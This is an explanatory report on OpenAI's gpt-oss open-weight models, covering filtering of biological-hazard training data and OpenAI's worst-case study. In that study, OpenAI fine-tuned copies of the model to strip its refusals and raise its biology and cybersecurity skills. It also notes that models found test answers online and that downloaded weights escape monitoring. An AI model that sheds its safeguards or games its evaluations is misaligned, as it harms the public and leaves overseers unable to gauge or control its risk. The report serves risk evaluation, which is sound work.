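# OpenAI's gpt-oss release: filtered training data and the worst-case fine-tuning study

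## What did OpenAI release, and why does releasing weights change the safety question?

gpt-oss is a pair of language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published on 5 August 2025. Both are open-weight models: anyone can download their trained parameters (the "weights", the numbers that determine how a model responds), run them on their own hardware and modify them. They were the company's first open-weight language models since GPT-2, which dates from 2019, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025). Before the release OpenAI screened some material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) hazards out of the training data. It then trained private copies of the larger model to be as dangerous as it could make them in biology and cybersecurity, a procedure it calls malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI concluded that even these copies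 fell short of the level at which its own rules demand special safeguards, and it gave that finding as one of its reasons for going ahead.

### The two models

gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion parameters and gpt-oss-20b has 20.9 billion, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Both use a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which each layer contains many small subnetworks, 128 in the larger model and 32 in the smaller, and a router picks four of them for each token (a word or fragment of a word). The larger model therefore computes with about 5.1 billion parameters per token and the smaller with 3.6 billion, so both need little computation for their size. OpenAI also compressed most of the weights to 4.25 bits per parameter, which lets gpt-oss-120b fit on a single data-centre graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. gpt-oss-20b needs only 16 GB, an amount many laptops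 have.

Both models handle text only. They write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, at one of three levels of effort, and can search the web and run Python code if the operator connects those tools. The licence is Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that allows commercial use and modification. OpenAI also attached a usage policy, but it has no technical means of enforcing the policy on other people's computers. The journalist Goldman (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* that the company released the weights but not its training data or methods.

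In general ability gpt-oss-120b came close to o4-mini, a compact reasoning model that OpenAI was then offering as a hosted service, and on most tests it trailed the larger o3. OpenAI reported these scores, in per cent, with the gpt-oss models at their highest reasoning setting:

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025, with tools) | 97.9 | 98.7 | 99.5 | 98.4 |
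| PhD-level science (GPQA Diamond, no tools) | 80.1 | 71.5 | 81.4 | 83.3 |
| Expert-level questions (HLE, with tools) | 19.0 | 17.3 | 17.7 | 24.9 |
| Software engineering (SWE-bench Verified) | 62.4 | 60.7 | 68.1 | 69.1 |

gpt-oss-120b was weak at recalling facts. On SimpleQA, a set of four thousand short factual questions, it answered 16.8% correctly without web access, compared with 23.4% for o4-mini. OpenAI attributed this to the model's size, since smaller models store less knowledge of the world, and noted that browsing tends to help. An attacker could also give the model web access, so a test of dangerous knowledge without it may understate what the model can do.

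### Training, refusals and fine-tuning

Developers build a model like this in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they train the model on an enormous body of text, adjusting its parameters to predict each next token. Most of its knowledge, including any about pathogens, comes from this stage. The text for gpt-oss contained trillions of tokens, with an emphasis on science, coding and general knowledge and a cut-off of June 2024. OpenAI applied its CBRN filter at this stage to automatically remove documents on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. Training the larger model took 2.1 million hours of processor time on Nvidia's H100 chips, and anyone who downloads the weights gets the result of that training for free.

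Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant that reasons, uses tools and follows instructions. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI says its reasoning models learn in this way to try different strategies and recognise their own mistakes. Post-training also teaches the model to refuse requests that break OpenAI's policies, such as those for help with a weapon.

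Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a much smaller and more specialised dataset. A hospital might fine-tune gpt-oss on clinical notes. Fine-tuning can also remove refusals, because a refusal is a learned tendency stored in the same parameters as everything else the model has learned, and further training can reverse it. People do this routinely, and *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) points to "uncensored" versions of many existing open-weight models that were already in public circulation.

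### What changes when the weights are public

A user of a hosted model sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back. The developer can read the traffic, block an answer, close an account or withdraw the model. OpenAI relies heavily on this control in its precautions for ChatGPT agent, a hosted product that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a fast classifier checks all of the product's traffic for biological content and passes what it finds to a second model, which determines whether the user may see the answer. Staff and automated systems look for and ban accounts that seek help with biological threats, and in extreme cases the company may notify the police. When someone finds a way around the protections, a response team patches it.

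OpenAI loses these controls once someone downloads the weights. It can't see the prompts, and if it learned of a misuse, it couldn't cut off access to the model. The think tank CNAS (2024) described the release of weights as "effectively irreversible" for this reason, adding that nobody can recall them if new techniques later unlock a worrying capability. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which studied open-weight models in 2024, similarly wrote that the measures that protect a hosted model "do not reliably work" once the weights are widely available.

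OpenAI had made this argument itself in a comment to the NTIA dated 27 March 2024. The comment described working with Microsoft to disrupt state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2024). If those models' weights had been public, the company wrote, the hackers could have run them on their own machines without any contact with the developer.

Developers of open-weight models had commonly estimated harm by reporting how often the model refuses unsafe prompts. The key flaw in this method, according to Wallace and colleagues, is that it tests only the version the developer releases, which others can then modify. In their tests, the released gpt-oss model scored 0.0 on a set of long written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. That score does not show what the model would produce if someone trained it to stop refusing. An attacker could also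 train it on specialist material, which may add skills that the released model lacks.

OpenAI had also committed in advance to a standard for testing open-weight releases. It told the NTIA in a comment that a rigorous assessment should cover a "reasonable range" of the changes an attacker could realistically make to the model, fine-tuning among them. OpenAI quoted this passage in the gpt-oss model card as the basis for what it did. The word "reasonable" doesn't specify, for example, how much money, data and skill to assume the attacker has.

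### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI used the 15 April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's internal policy on severe risks, to decide whether a modified model would be too dangerous. The policy defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It covers three "Tracked Categories" of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). OpenAI had moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to a lower tier of research topics, partly because outsiders cannot fully study nuclear weapons work without classified information. The release decision therefore depended on tests for only some of the four kinds of hazard that the training-data filter covered.

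In each tracked category, OpenAI defines two levels: High, at which a model could significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, at which it could open up new ones. For biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives "novices" meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the field. The help counts only if it lets them do more than they could with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent would count as Critical.

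Nobody can measure this directly without asking novices to make weapons. OpenAI instead runs automated tests of related skills, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure. For each test, it sets in advance a score that would suggest the model may have reached High. The Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders, weighs the results with other evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's management, so the scores inform a finding of High but don't determine it.

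For a hosted model, such a finding means OpenAI must put safeguards in place that sufficiently reduce the risk before it deploys the model. For an open-weight model, it would nearly rule out release. OpenAI lists three kinds of safeguard against malicious users: training the model to refuse robustly, monitoring for misuse, and limiting access to trusted people. Fine-tuning defeats the first, and the other two are impossible once anyone can download the weights. Whether gpt-oss was safe to release under the framework therefore depended almost entirely on how capable it could become, so the decision relied heavily on how well that capability was measured.

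For that measurement, the policy calls for tests that approximate what a real adversary could extract, such as fine-tuning the model if the developer plans to release its weights. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full capability through training, tools or repeated attempts. OpenAI treats the result of any single round as a lower bound because techniques keep improving. If later tests of a hosted model reveal more capability, the company can tighten its controls. It can also retest gpt-oss, but it cannot tighten controls on copies that people have already downloaded.

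### From announcement to release

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the plan for an open-weight model in March 2025, two months after conceding that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on openness. Goldman linked both moves to the success of Chinese open models, especially DeepSeek's. While OpenAI prepared the open model, its hosted models were approaching the High threshold in biology.

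OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had judged o3 and o4-mini to be below High in all three categories. In their system card, however, OpenAI wrote that several of its biology tests showed its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, and that it expected to cross the threshold in the near future. In June, Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) quoted Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as expecting "some of the successors" of o3 to reach that level.

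Altman postponed the open model twice. In June he moved it to later in the summer. On about 12 July, a week before the new launch date, he delayed it again, and this time the stated reason was safety, as the team wanted to run more tests and review "high-risk areas". The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) also quoted Aidan Clark, who led research on the model, as saying "This one can't be deprecated". OpenAI now labels o3 and o4-mini as no longer in production, whereas copies of gpt-oss will keep working for as long as anyone stores them.

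On 17 July, between the second delay and the release, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. Fortune (2025) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had classified a product that way, and took the classification to mean that the model can give novices meaningful help. But OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" of such help and was acting as a precaution, because small improvements from each model to the next were adding up. It soon took the same precaution with gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in its GPT-5 family.

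OpenAI released the gpt-oss weights 19 days after ChatGPT agent, a close relative of o3 that it was treating as High in biology. It had judged o3 itself to be below High. These two decisions made o3 the natural benchmark for a maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss. The comparison is demanding for an open-weight model because o3 was officially below the High threshold, but it is also uncomfortable because, by OpenAI's own account, o3 was not far below it.

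The released version of gpt-oss-120b did not reach the warning scores for High in any of the three categories. OpenAI then asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach High in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance the frontier of biological capability among open models. The first question concerns absolute risk, the total danger from the model regardless of what else is available. The second concerns marginal risk, the danger that the release adds to what people can already download. OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight than in earlier launches because it could do little to intervene after the release. Showing that the model stayed below High would not settle the second question, since it could still be the best model an attacker can get.

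## What was filtered from the training data, and did it lower biological capability?

OpenAI made two changes to the pretraining data of gpt-oss to limit what the model would learn about biological hazards. It screened the data with the CBRN filters it had built for GPT-4o, and it downsampled several biology datasets to about half their size. Wallace and colleagues describe both changes, while the gpt-oss model card covers only the filters. OpenAI tested whether the downsampling had weakened the model in biology and found no substantial effect, but it published no test of the filters.

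### What OpenAI has disclosed about the filters

In the model card, OpenAI wrote that it had filtered the data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the GPT-4o filters. Elsewhere in the card, it wrote that it had removed "certain harmful data" related to CBRN. The card does not explain how the filters work, but OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes them in one sentence. OpenAI used its Moderation API and a set of "safety classifiers" to remove data that could contribute to harmful content or "information hazards". The Moderation API is OpenAI's general service for screening content, and a classifier is a program that estimates how likely a document is to belong to a category. The listed targets include child sexual abuse material, hateful content, violence and CBRN. OpenAI did not specify which of the two tools dealt with CBRN.

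In the same passage OpenAI ranked filtering below its other safeguards. It wrote that most effective testing and mitigation happens after pretraining, because filtering alone cannot address "nuanced and context-specific harms". This ranking is sensible for a hosted model, because a company that can see the conversation has some chance of telling whether a question about growing a virus comes from a vaccine laboratory or an attacker. For an open-weight model the ranking reverses, because an attacker can get around refusals and monitoring but cannot easily bring out knowledge that the model never acquired. The filters therefore matter more for gpt-oss than they did for the model OpenAI designed them for.

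Outsiders can't judge how good they are. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, noted that several leading developers, OpenAI among them, had mentioned filtering harmful material, and that none had given precise details of what they removed, how they did it, how much they removed or how they checked the result. O'Brien and Casper's group, from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, had built a filter of its own for biological material and published nearly everything about it. The comparison gives an idea of what OpenAI left out:

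| Detail | OpenAI, for gpt-oss | O'Brien and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Moderation API and "safety classifiers" | List of 6,178 terms; in some versions, a classifier then reviews the documents it flags |
| Rule for removal | Undisclosed | Two or more listed terms; where the classifier is used, also a score above 0.0105 |
| Share of documents removed | Undisclosed | 8.42% in the main training stage and 9.36% in the last stage (term list only) |
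| Share of hazardous documents caught | Undisclosed | About 98% (term list only) |
| Share of flagged documents that were hazardous | Undisclosed | 44% to 58% (term list only) |
| Effect on an otherwise identical model | Not reported | Reported |

"Hazardous" here refers to published papers on topics close to biological weapons, which the group used as a harmless stand-in for truly dangerous material. The group deliberately filtered too much, so about half of what the term list flagged was benign.

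The amount of data a classifier removes depends heavily on its cut-off score. When O'Brien and colleagues raised their classifier's cut-off from 0.0105 to 0.5, the share of documents removed from the last training stage fell from 4.96% to 2.02%. Without the cut-off, even a full description of the GPT-4o classifiers would not show how strictly OpenAI filtered the gpt-oss data. OpenAI has also not named the biology datasets it downsampled or explained why it chose a factor of two.

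OpenAI's later documents are no more specific. The training data section of the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published two days after gpt-oss, again mentions the Moderation API and safety classifiers, but its only example of what they keep out is explicit material, such as sexual content involving a minor. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used almost the same sentence without mentioning the Moderation API, and wrote that the classifiers "help prevent or reduce" the use of such content. OpenAI's public summary of GPT-6 Astra's training content, prepared under the EU's AI Act, lists "safety filtering before training" alongside quality filtering and deduplication. In an overview of Astra's safety, OpenAI also credited part of the model's improved alignment to the composition of its pretraining data. None of these passages mentions CBRN, but that isn't evidence that OpenAI stopped filtering for it, since a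 hosted model has other protections and the company may see less reason to describe data filtering.

### The comparison with o4-mini

To test whether the downsampling had any effect, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which roughly matches it on general tests but was trained without the same downsampling. They gave both models the same anti-refusal training, so that refusals would not lower either model's score, and tested them on general and biology-related benchmarks.

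If two models have similar general capability but one was trained on less biology data, that one should do worse on biology tests. Wallace and colleagues therefore expected o4-mini to outperform gpt-oss on biology, but the two models performed similarly on both general and biology tests. The researchers described gpt-oss's biology performance as "not off trend" and concluded that the downsampling "did not have a substantial effect".

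The result depends on what one takes the trend to be. The two models are close on some general tests and far apart on others, as scores from the OpenAI model card show. They are for the released models, in per cent, with gpt-oss at its highest reasoning setting:

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | o4-mini | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 80.1 | 81.4 | −1.3 |
| College-level exams (MMLU) | 90.0 | 93.0 | −3.0 |
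| The same exams in 14 other languages (MMMLU) | 81.3 | 85.2 | −3.9 |
| Facts about people (PersonQA) | 29.8 | 35.6 | −5.8 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 16.8 | 23.4 | −6.6 |
| Health conversations (HealthBench) | 57.6 | 50.1 | +7.5 |
| Difficult health conversations (HealthBench Hard) | 30.0 | 17.5 | +12.5 |

gpt-oss nearly keeps up where a test rewards reasoning, trails where it rewards recall, and leads on conversations about health. Wallace and colleagues named GPQA and the AIME mathematics competition as their examples of general tests, and both lean heavily on reasoning. Against SimpleQA, one would expect gpt-oss to do worse than o4-mini on any biology test that depends on remembered facts, with or without downsampling. That it did about as well suggests that the biology tests don't depend much on such facts, or that the models could look them up. OpenAI did let both models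 browse the web in at least one of its biology tests, the long written questions about biological threats, and a model that finds a missing fact online scores the same as one that remembers it.

Small effects would also be hard to detect. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that some of their tests have confidence intervals several points wide. One of OpenAI's laboratory troubleshooting tests has 108 questions, so a score of 40% would have a margin of error of about nine points either way.

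The two models differ in much more than their biology data. o4-mini accepts images and gpt-oss does not, and OpenAI has not published o4-mini's size or the make-up of its training data. Any of these differences could have hidden or offset a loss of biological capability. A clean test would be to train the same model twice, once with the full biology datasets and once with half. For gpt-oss-120b, that would mean repeating the whole training run, but gpt-oss-20b took just over a tenth as many processor-hours, and OpenAI could have used an even smaller model.

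### What the comparison leaves open about the filters

Wallace and colleagues call the change they tested "filtering" in some places and "downsampling" in others. They conclude that "pre-training filtering did not lead to easy wins", but the only difference they name between the two models is downsampling. They don't say whether o4-mini's data went through the CBRN filters. It may well have, because OpenAI was already using them for GPT-4o in 2024 and released o4-mini in April 2025. In that case, both models lacked the same documents, and comparing them can't show how much those documents affect biological capability. If o4-mini's data was unfiltered, the comparison would test the filters and the downsampling together, and the similar scores would suggest that the filters also had little effect.

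Their description of the downsampling also varies. In their chart caption, they write that gpt-oss had half as much biology-related pretraining data as o4-mini. In the main text, they write that OpenAI halved "several" biology datasets. General web data also contains plenty of biology, and if OpenAI did not downsample it, the total fell by less than half.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guessed from the published scores that the filtering did very little, but put the chance of a large effect at about 40%. Greenblatt had hoped filtering would remove enough virology text to sharply lower scores on virology troubleshooting, but saw no such drop. A researcher who studies data filtering replied that nobody could draw strong conclusions, because OpenAI had not disclosed how much effort it put in, how much data it removed or how sophisticated its methods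 were. The researcher thought a company could share far more without giving away trade secrets.

Greenblatt's observation is some evidence that the filter was weak. The evidence would be stronger with an unfiltered gpt-oss for comparison, since nobody knows what that model would have scored. OpenAI may also have deliberately left ordinary virology in the training data. Much of what helps with a failed experiment is routine laboratory method, which a filter aimed at hazardous documents would not remove.

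### Why halving the data may cost little

Even a perfect experiment might have found almost no effect from the downsampling. Suppose that a model's score on a biology test grows with the logarithm of the amount of biology text in its training data, and that every tenfold increase in text adds 5 points. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from OpenAI. The change in score is then

5 × log₁₀(new amount ÷ old amount).

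Halving the text changes the score by 5 × log₁₀(0.5), a loss of about 1.5 points. Removing 90% of it lowers the score by 5 points, and removing 99% lowers it by 10. A test with a hundred questions would be too noisy to detect a loss of 1.5 points.

Halving a dataset also rarely removes a fact. Suppose OpenAI kept each document with a 50% chance, and a fact appears in n documents. The chance that at least one copy remains is 1 − (1/2)ⁿ, which is 50% for one document, 97% for five and 99.9% for ten. Downsampling could instead mean showing the model each document once rather than twice, in which case no document would be missing.

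A strict filter, by contrast, targets every document on a hazardous topic, so it removes the rare paper along with its many summaries. The model might then never see the fact. A finding that half the data is about as good as all of it is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a filter removes nearly everything on a narrow subject.

### Could an attacker put the documents back?

Wallace and colleagues wrote that the o4-mini comparison "may suggest" that adversaries could not make quick gains by continuing to pretrain gpt-oss on biology-related data. The arithmetic above supports this for more of the same kind of text, because if halving the data lowers the score by 1.5 points, doubling it again raises the score by the same amount.

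But an attacker would have little reason to collect more ordinary biology text. The documents the CBRN filters removed would be more useful, since the model has seen almost none of them if the filters worked. The first documents on an unfamiliar subject can teach a model much more than another thousand on a familiar one. Reinforcement learning, which the study used, is a slow way to teach a model new facts. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that many harmful capabilities come from combining knowledge of the world, and that further pretraining, for example on the removed documents, might add to what they achieved with reinforcement learning.

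OpenAI reported no experiment that restored the filtered documents, although few others could have run one as easily. It had the model and the training systems, and its filters had already identified the relevant documents. If restoring them had made the model better at the biology tests, that would have meant the filters had removed something useful and OpenAI's worst-case estimate was too low. If it had made no difference, the estimate would be more secure, but the filters would not be much of a safeguard.

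Web search may partly reconcile the two claims, because the fine-tuned biology model could use it to find some of the missing material. The filters might then hinder someone who runs the model offline but hardly affect someone who gives it web access. This holds only for material that is public and easy to find, and looking up a page does not give a model everything it would learn from training on thousands of papers in the field.

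An attacker would also have to assemble the documents. O'Brien and colleagues think this could become the main obstacle to such attacks, because computing time is cheap by comparison. They note that the WMDP question sets and paper collections, which cover only harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, cost more than $200,000 to make. From this they infer that good attack data might cost tens of thousands of dollars and take considerable expert help, and that truly hazardous data could be much harder to get. Wallace and colleagues, however, assume an attacker who can collect specialist data and spend millions of dollars on computing alone, so the price of the documents would not be decisive.

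### What strict filtering achieved in a smaller model

O'Brien and colleagues ran the controlled experiment that is missing for gpt-oss, but on much smaller models. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, varying only the filtering. In the strictest version, they dropped every document containing two or more terms from their list. In a milder version, they used the list alone for the main stage of training, then in the last stage had the classifier review the documents the list flagged and restored those it classified as harmless.

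They measured the result with the biology questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. The test has a weakness. A program that always picks the longest answer gets 46% right, where guessing among four options should give 25%. The group therefore used two harder versions. One kept only the 868 questions that three other language models could not answer from the options alone. In the other, with 1,076 questions, the model never saw the options side by side, and the researchers measured how probable it found each one separately. The scores, in per cent, were:

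| Training data | Harder multiple choice | Options scored separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Strictest filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Milder filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |

The strictest filter reduced the model to guessing when it could not compare the answer options. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the filters removed only about half of the model's advantage over chance, or slightly less. They hardly affected its general knowledge. The classifier version of the filter used less than 1% of the computing power used for training, so the computing power required is not a good reason for a developer to skip filtering.

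The filtered models also resisted acquiring the knowledge when the researchers attacked them by fine-tuning on 24,453 papers close to the subject of the test, for 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens. Defences added after pretraining failed more than ten times sooner. One such defence, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful topics. Fine-tuning on even ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid it but left the filtered models unchanged. O'Brien and colleagues presented the work in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

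O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount" of fine-tuning. It took them about 17 hours on two processors, so anyone able to do that much could do more. Filtered models can also still use information in the prompt. The group wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and when the models were given the relevant abstract with each question, the filtered ones did well, as did the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking to the filter prevented this, but no combination of defences worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. Since gpt-oss can search the web, even a perfect filter would have left the same weakness. O'Brien and colleagues note in the filter's favour that if a search engine can find the material, the attacker could have read it without a model, so the model's help is worth less.

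A second experiment used a filter closer in scope to OpenAI's. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to find and remove CBRN material from the pretraining data of Anthropic models. This lowered the models' above-chance accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% and preserved their useful abilities. For example, a model that scored 40% on a test where guessing gives 25% would drop to 35%, still keeping two-thirds of its advantage over guessing.

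### Why the results differ

The most obvious difference is that O'Brien and colleagues removed documents, while OpenAI's comparison tested downsampling by half. The two results do not conflict. The CBRN filters may well have lowered gpt-oss's biological knowledge while the downsampling did nothing, which would be consistent with OpenAI's comparison.

If the filters did little, they may not have been strict enough. O'Brien and colleagues accepted the loss of many harmless documents in order to miss very few hazardous ones. A company that sells models to scientists and doctors has reasons to keep more of the harmless documents, even if more hazardous ones get through, and the filters were taken from GPT-4o, which is sold to such users. How strict OpenAI made them is unknown.

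Scale could also matter. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on several times as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used. A filter that catches 98% of hazardous documents misses 200 if there are 10,000 of them and 2,000 if there are 100,000. A larger model is also better at remembering what it has seen only a few times, and at inferring a missing fact from related ones that no filter would flag. O'Brien and colleagues list the effect of scale as a question for further research, and their models were weak even for their size.

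Finally, the tests measure different things. WMDP tests knowledge of specific facts, and O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works against such knowledge because it comes from a small set of documents. By contrast, they note that filtering has not reliably suppressed tendencies such as toxicity. OpenAI's biology tests include many questions about why an experiment failed or what is wrong with a procedure. A model can answer some of these by reasoning from general biology, and gpt-oss had extensive training in reasoning after the filtering. Low WMDP scores in a small model without such training are therefore weak evidence that filtering would limit the performance of a large reasoning model on laboratory problems.

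## How did OpenAI build a worst-case version of the model?

OpenAI took a nearly finished copy of gpt-oss-120b, trained it to stop refusing, and trained it further in two separate runs, one for biology and one for cybersecurity. It used the same reinforcement learning system it uses to train its own reasoning models. Wallace and colleagues wanted to know how capable the resulting models were compared with existing ones, how far stronger elicitation could raise their scores, and how easily someone outside OpenAI could do the same. They left the final judgement on risk to the company's wider review.

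OpenAI first tried the method on another model, o4-mini. METR (2025), which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and was one of the study's outside reviewers, received an early draft with preliminary results for a maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini. OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments after hearing the reviewers' comments.

### The imagined attacker

The study simulates an attacker with technical expertise, knowledge of machine learning and strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning. This attacker can collect specialist data on harmful subjects and spend a seven-figure sum in US dollars on computing, but can't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. A group that could do so would gain little from the release.

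Money alone doesn't clearly separate the two kinds of attacker. At an illustrative rental price of $2 per processor-hour, the 2.1 million hours that went into gpt-oss-120b would cost $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum. At that price, even $1 million would buy 500,000 hours, almost a quarter of the original training run. The main obstacles to starting from scratch would be the expertise, the data and the cost of all the trial runs before a successful one. Wallace and colleagues don't report what their own runs cost, and OpenAI put off estimating the cost of such an attack.

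The study assumes a skilled attacker, although OpenAI's definition of High capability in biology concerns help for novices. No novice could carry out the training, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that even assembling some of the datasets probably took more expertise than a novice has. They treat the result as an upper bound on the help a novice could get. Assuming a skilled attacker also makes practical sense because one capable group could do the training once and pass the modified weights on to people without those skills.

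Harmful capability can also increase by accident. Wallace and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a model for ordinary science or security work may increase it, because the same skills serve both purposes. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the new weights for others to build on. An attacker who started from those weights would not have to pay for the start-up's training. METR notes that this case fell outside OpenAI's threat model and OpenAI did not ask the reviewers to consider it.

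### Why OpenAI expected targeted gains

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it would run tests of this kind with the most capable settings, a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and the best available "scaffolds" (the software and tools around a model that let it work through a task). In the gpt-oss study, OpenAI therefore kept the model at its highest reasoning effort during both training and testing.

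Wallace and colleagues mainly used reinforcement learning to train the model. The common alternative is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Earlier researchers had used it to remove refusals from open-weight models, but imitating answers written by someone else can disturb how a reasoning model works through a problem. Wallace and colleagues found that their reinforcement learning could add skills and change refusal behaviour while largely preserving the model's reasoning. They tried supervised fine-tuning only briefly, in the cybersecurity part of the study, and it helped very little.

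Wallace and colleagues predicted that further training would bring "targeted improvements in specific high-risk areas" rather than a large gain in general capability. OpenAI had already put gpt-oss through extensive reinforcement learning on a broad range of problems, so it had probably made most of the easy gains in planning, tool use and persistence. Further training could still improve the model on subjects that the earlier training had covered thinly. A small gain would fit this prediction, but it would also fit a training run that was too short or had too little data.

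### Removing the refusals

The anti-refusal stage brought the model's refusal rate on unsafe prompts close to zero while maintaining its scores on general tests such as GPQA. OpenAI had used the same approach to make anti-refusal versions of other recent models, including ChatGPT agent.

The anti-refusal training let the researchers distinguish refusals from a lack of ability. OpenAI tested the anti-refusal model separately from the fully fine-tuned ones to show how much of any improvement came from compliance alone and how much came from the specialist training.

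Before anti-refusal training, refusals barely affected the scores on most of the tests. Of the paper's four main biology tests, only the long written questions about biological threats drew many refusals. The other three cover laboratory work in terms that give a safety-trained model little reason to refuse. In the cybersecurity tests, the original gpt-oss never refused. Anti-refusal training could therefore greatly change one biology score but was unlikely to change the other scores much.

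### The biology run

In the biology run, OpenAI combined specialist data with practice using a web browser. The released gpt-oss can already search the web. OpenAI improved this skill by having the model work through whole problems, alternating between reasoning, searching and reading the results, and rewarding it based on the outcome.

The data was of five kinds:

- published sets of biology and chemistry questions;
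- OpenAI's own collections, which included chemistry questions and material on tacit knowledge (practical know-how that specialists rarely write down), the latter made with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific;
- exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, which OpenAI added after the outside reviewers asked for more data of this type;
- the browsing tasks it had used to train deep research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web at length and writes a report;
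- the anti-refusal data.

In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in procedures, so targeted data had the most room to help there. The published questions included WMDP, the test that O'Brien and colleagues used to measure the effect of filtering. OpenAI had used WMDP to test deep research six months earlier, but after training on it, a high score would no longer have been evidence of the fine-tuned model's ability.

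Wallace and colleagues wrote that they focused on browsing because OpenAI's past work had shown that it "substantially improves" results on biological risk tests. The direct comparisons in OpenAI's *Deep research system card*, from February 2025, show smaller effects. Web access added about four points on a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, three on WMDP and one on a test of mistakes in laboratory procedures. Those figures are for a different model, which may have had more biological knowledge without browsing. Because gpt-oss had weak recall and filtered training data, it had more need of web access.

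### Keeping the answers out of reach

Browsing makes test scores harder to interpret because the model may find the answers online. OpenAI had seen this in its cybersecurity tests of deep research, where the model's success rate on professional-level puzzles was 29.6% with web access. The rate fell to 17.7% when OpenAI excluded attempts in which the model had come across hints or solutions. That was within the margin of error of the score without browsing, so most of the apparent benefit of web access had come from other people's published solutions.

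OpenAI blocked gpt-oss from websites that could reveal test answers. One of the biology tests, ProtocolQA, takes published laboratory procedures, inserts a serious error into each and asks how to fix it. A model that found the original procedure could identify the error by comparing the two versions, so OpenAI blocked sources such as protocols.io, a public repository of procedures. It also used a classifier to search the browsing records for signs of cheating, and OpenAI says staff reviewed every case the classifier flagged. To keep the comparison fair, OpenAI retested o3 on ProtocolQA with a block list.

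Real attackers could use the blocked sites as references, so scores obtained without them may slightly understate how useful the model would be in practice. Two of the biology tests, on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, largely avoid this trade-off because their questions have never been online.

The cybersecurity puzzles come from public competitions, and players often post their solutions. Wallace and colleagues had o3 search the web several times for every site that carried a puzzle's solution or source code, and they blocked everything it found. They also blocked any page that contained a puzzle's answer or name, except for a few names that were ordinary security terms. They saw no instance of the model using its browser to cheat.

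### The cybersecurity run

The puzzles are known as capture-the-flag challenges. The player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program or system and retrieves a hidden string of text, the "flag". They suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check whether the model has found the flag. Besides the browser, OpenAI gave the model a terminal in an isolated environment with common security-testing tools installed. It trained the model mostly on easier puzzles and kept the professional-level ones for the final test.

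The biology and cybersecurity runs produced separate models. OpenAI reported none trained on both subjects, but the threats it had in mind hardly overlap. In biology, it worried about a novice who needs expert guidance. In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues expected most of the catastrophic harm to come from advanced attackers who use AI to automate work they already know how to do.

### What the study left out

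OpenAI did no malicious fine-tuning for AI self-improvement, the third tracked category in its framework. A model reaches the High level in this category if its effect equals giving each OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", measured against what those researchers could do in 2024. Wallace and colleagues judged gpt-oss to be far from this level and thought a little more training would not get it there, because the original training had already included many software engineering and research tasks. OpenAI still ran its usual self-improvement tests on the released model and the anti-refusal version, and neither came close to High.

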